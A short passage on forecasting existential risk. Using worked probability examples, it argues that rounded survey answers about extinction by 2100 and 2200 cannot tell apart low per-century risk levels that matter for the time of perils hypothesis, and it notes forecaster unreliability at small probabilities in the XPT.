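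Forecasts that reach past 2100 give little information about how low the risk will eventually get, which matters most for the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose an expert gives a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. If the risk after that is 1% per century, the chance of extinction by 2200 is 6.94%. With a later risk of 0.1% it is 6.09%, and with 0.01% it is 6.01%. Rounded to whole percentages, these are 7%, 6% and 6%, so a survey with rounded answers can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% per century from one of 0.01%, although the safe future is worth ten times as much at the lower risk. Asking directly for the chance of extinction between 2100 and 2200, given survival to 2100, would avoid the rounding. But forecasters would then have to choose between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, and the XPT showed that their answers are unreliable at that scale.
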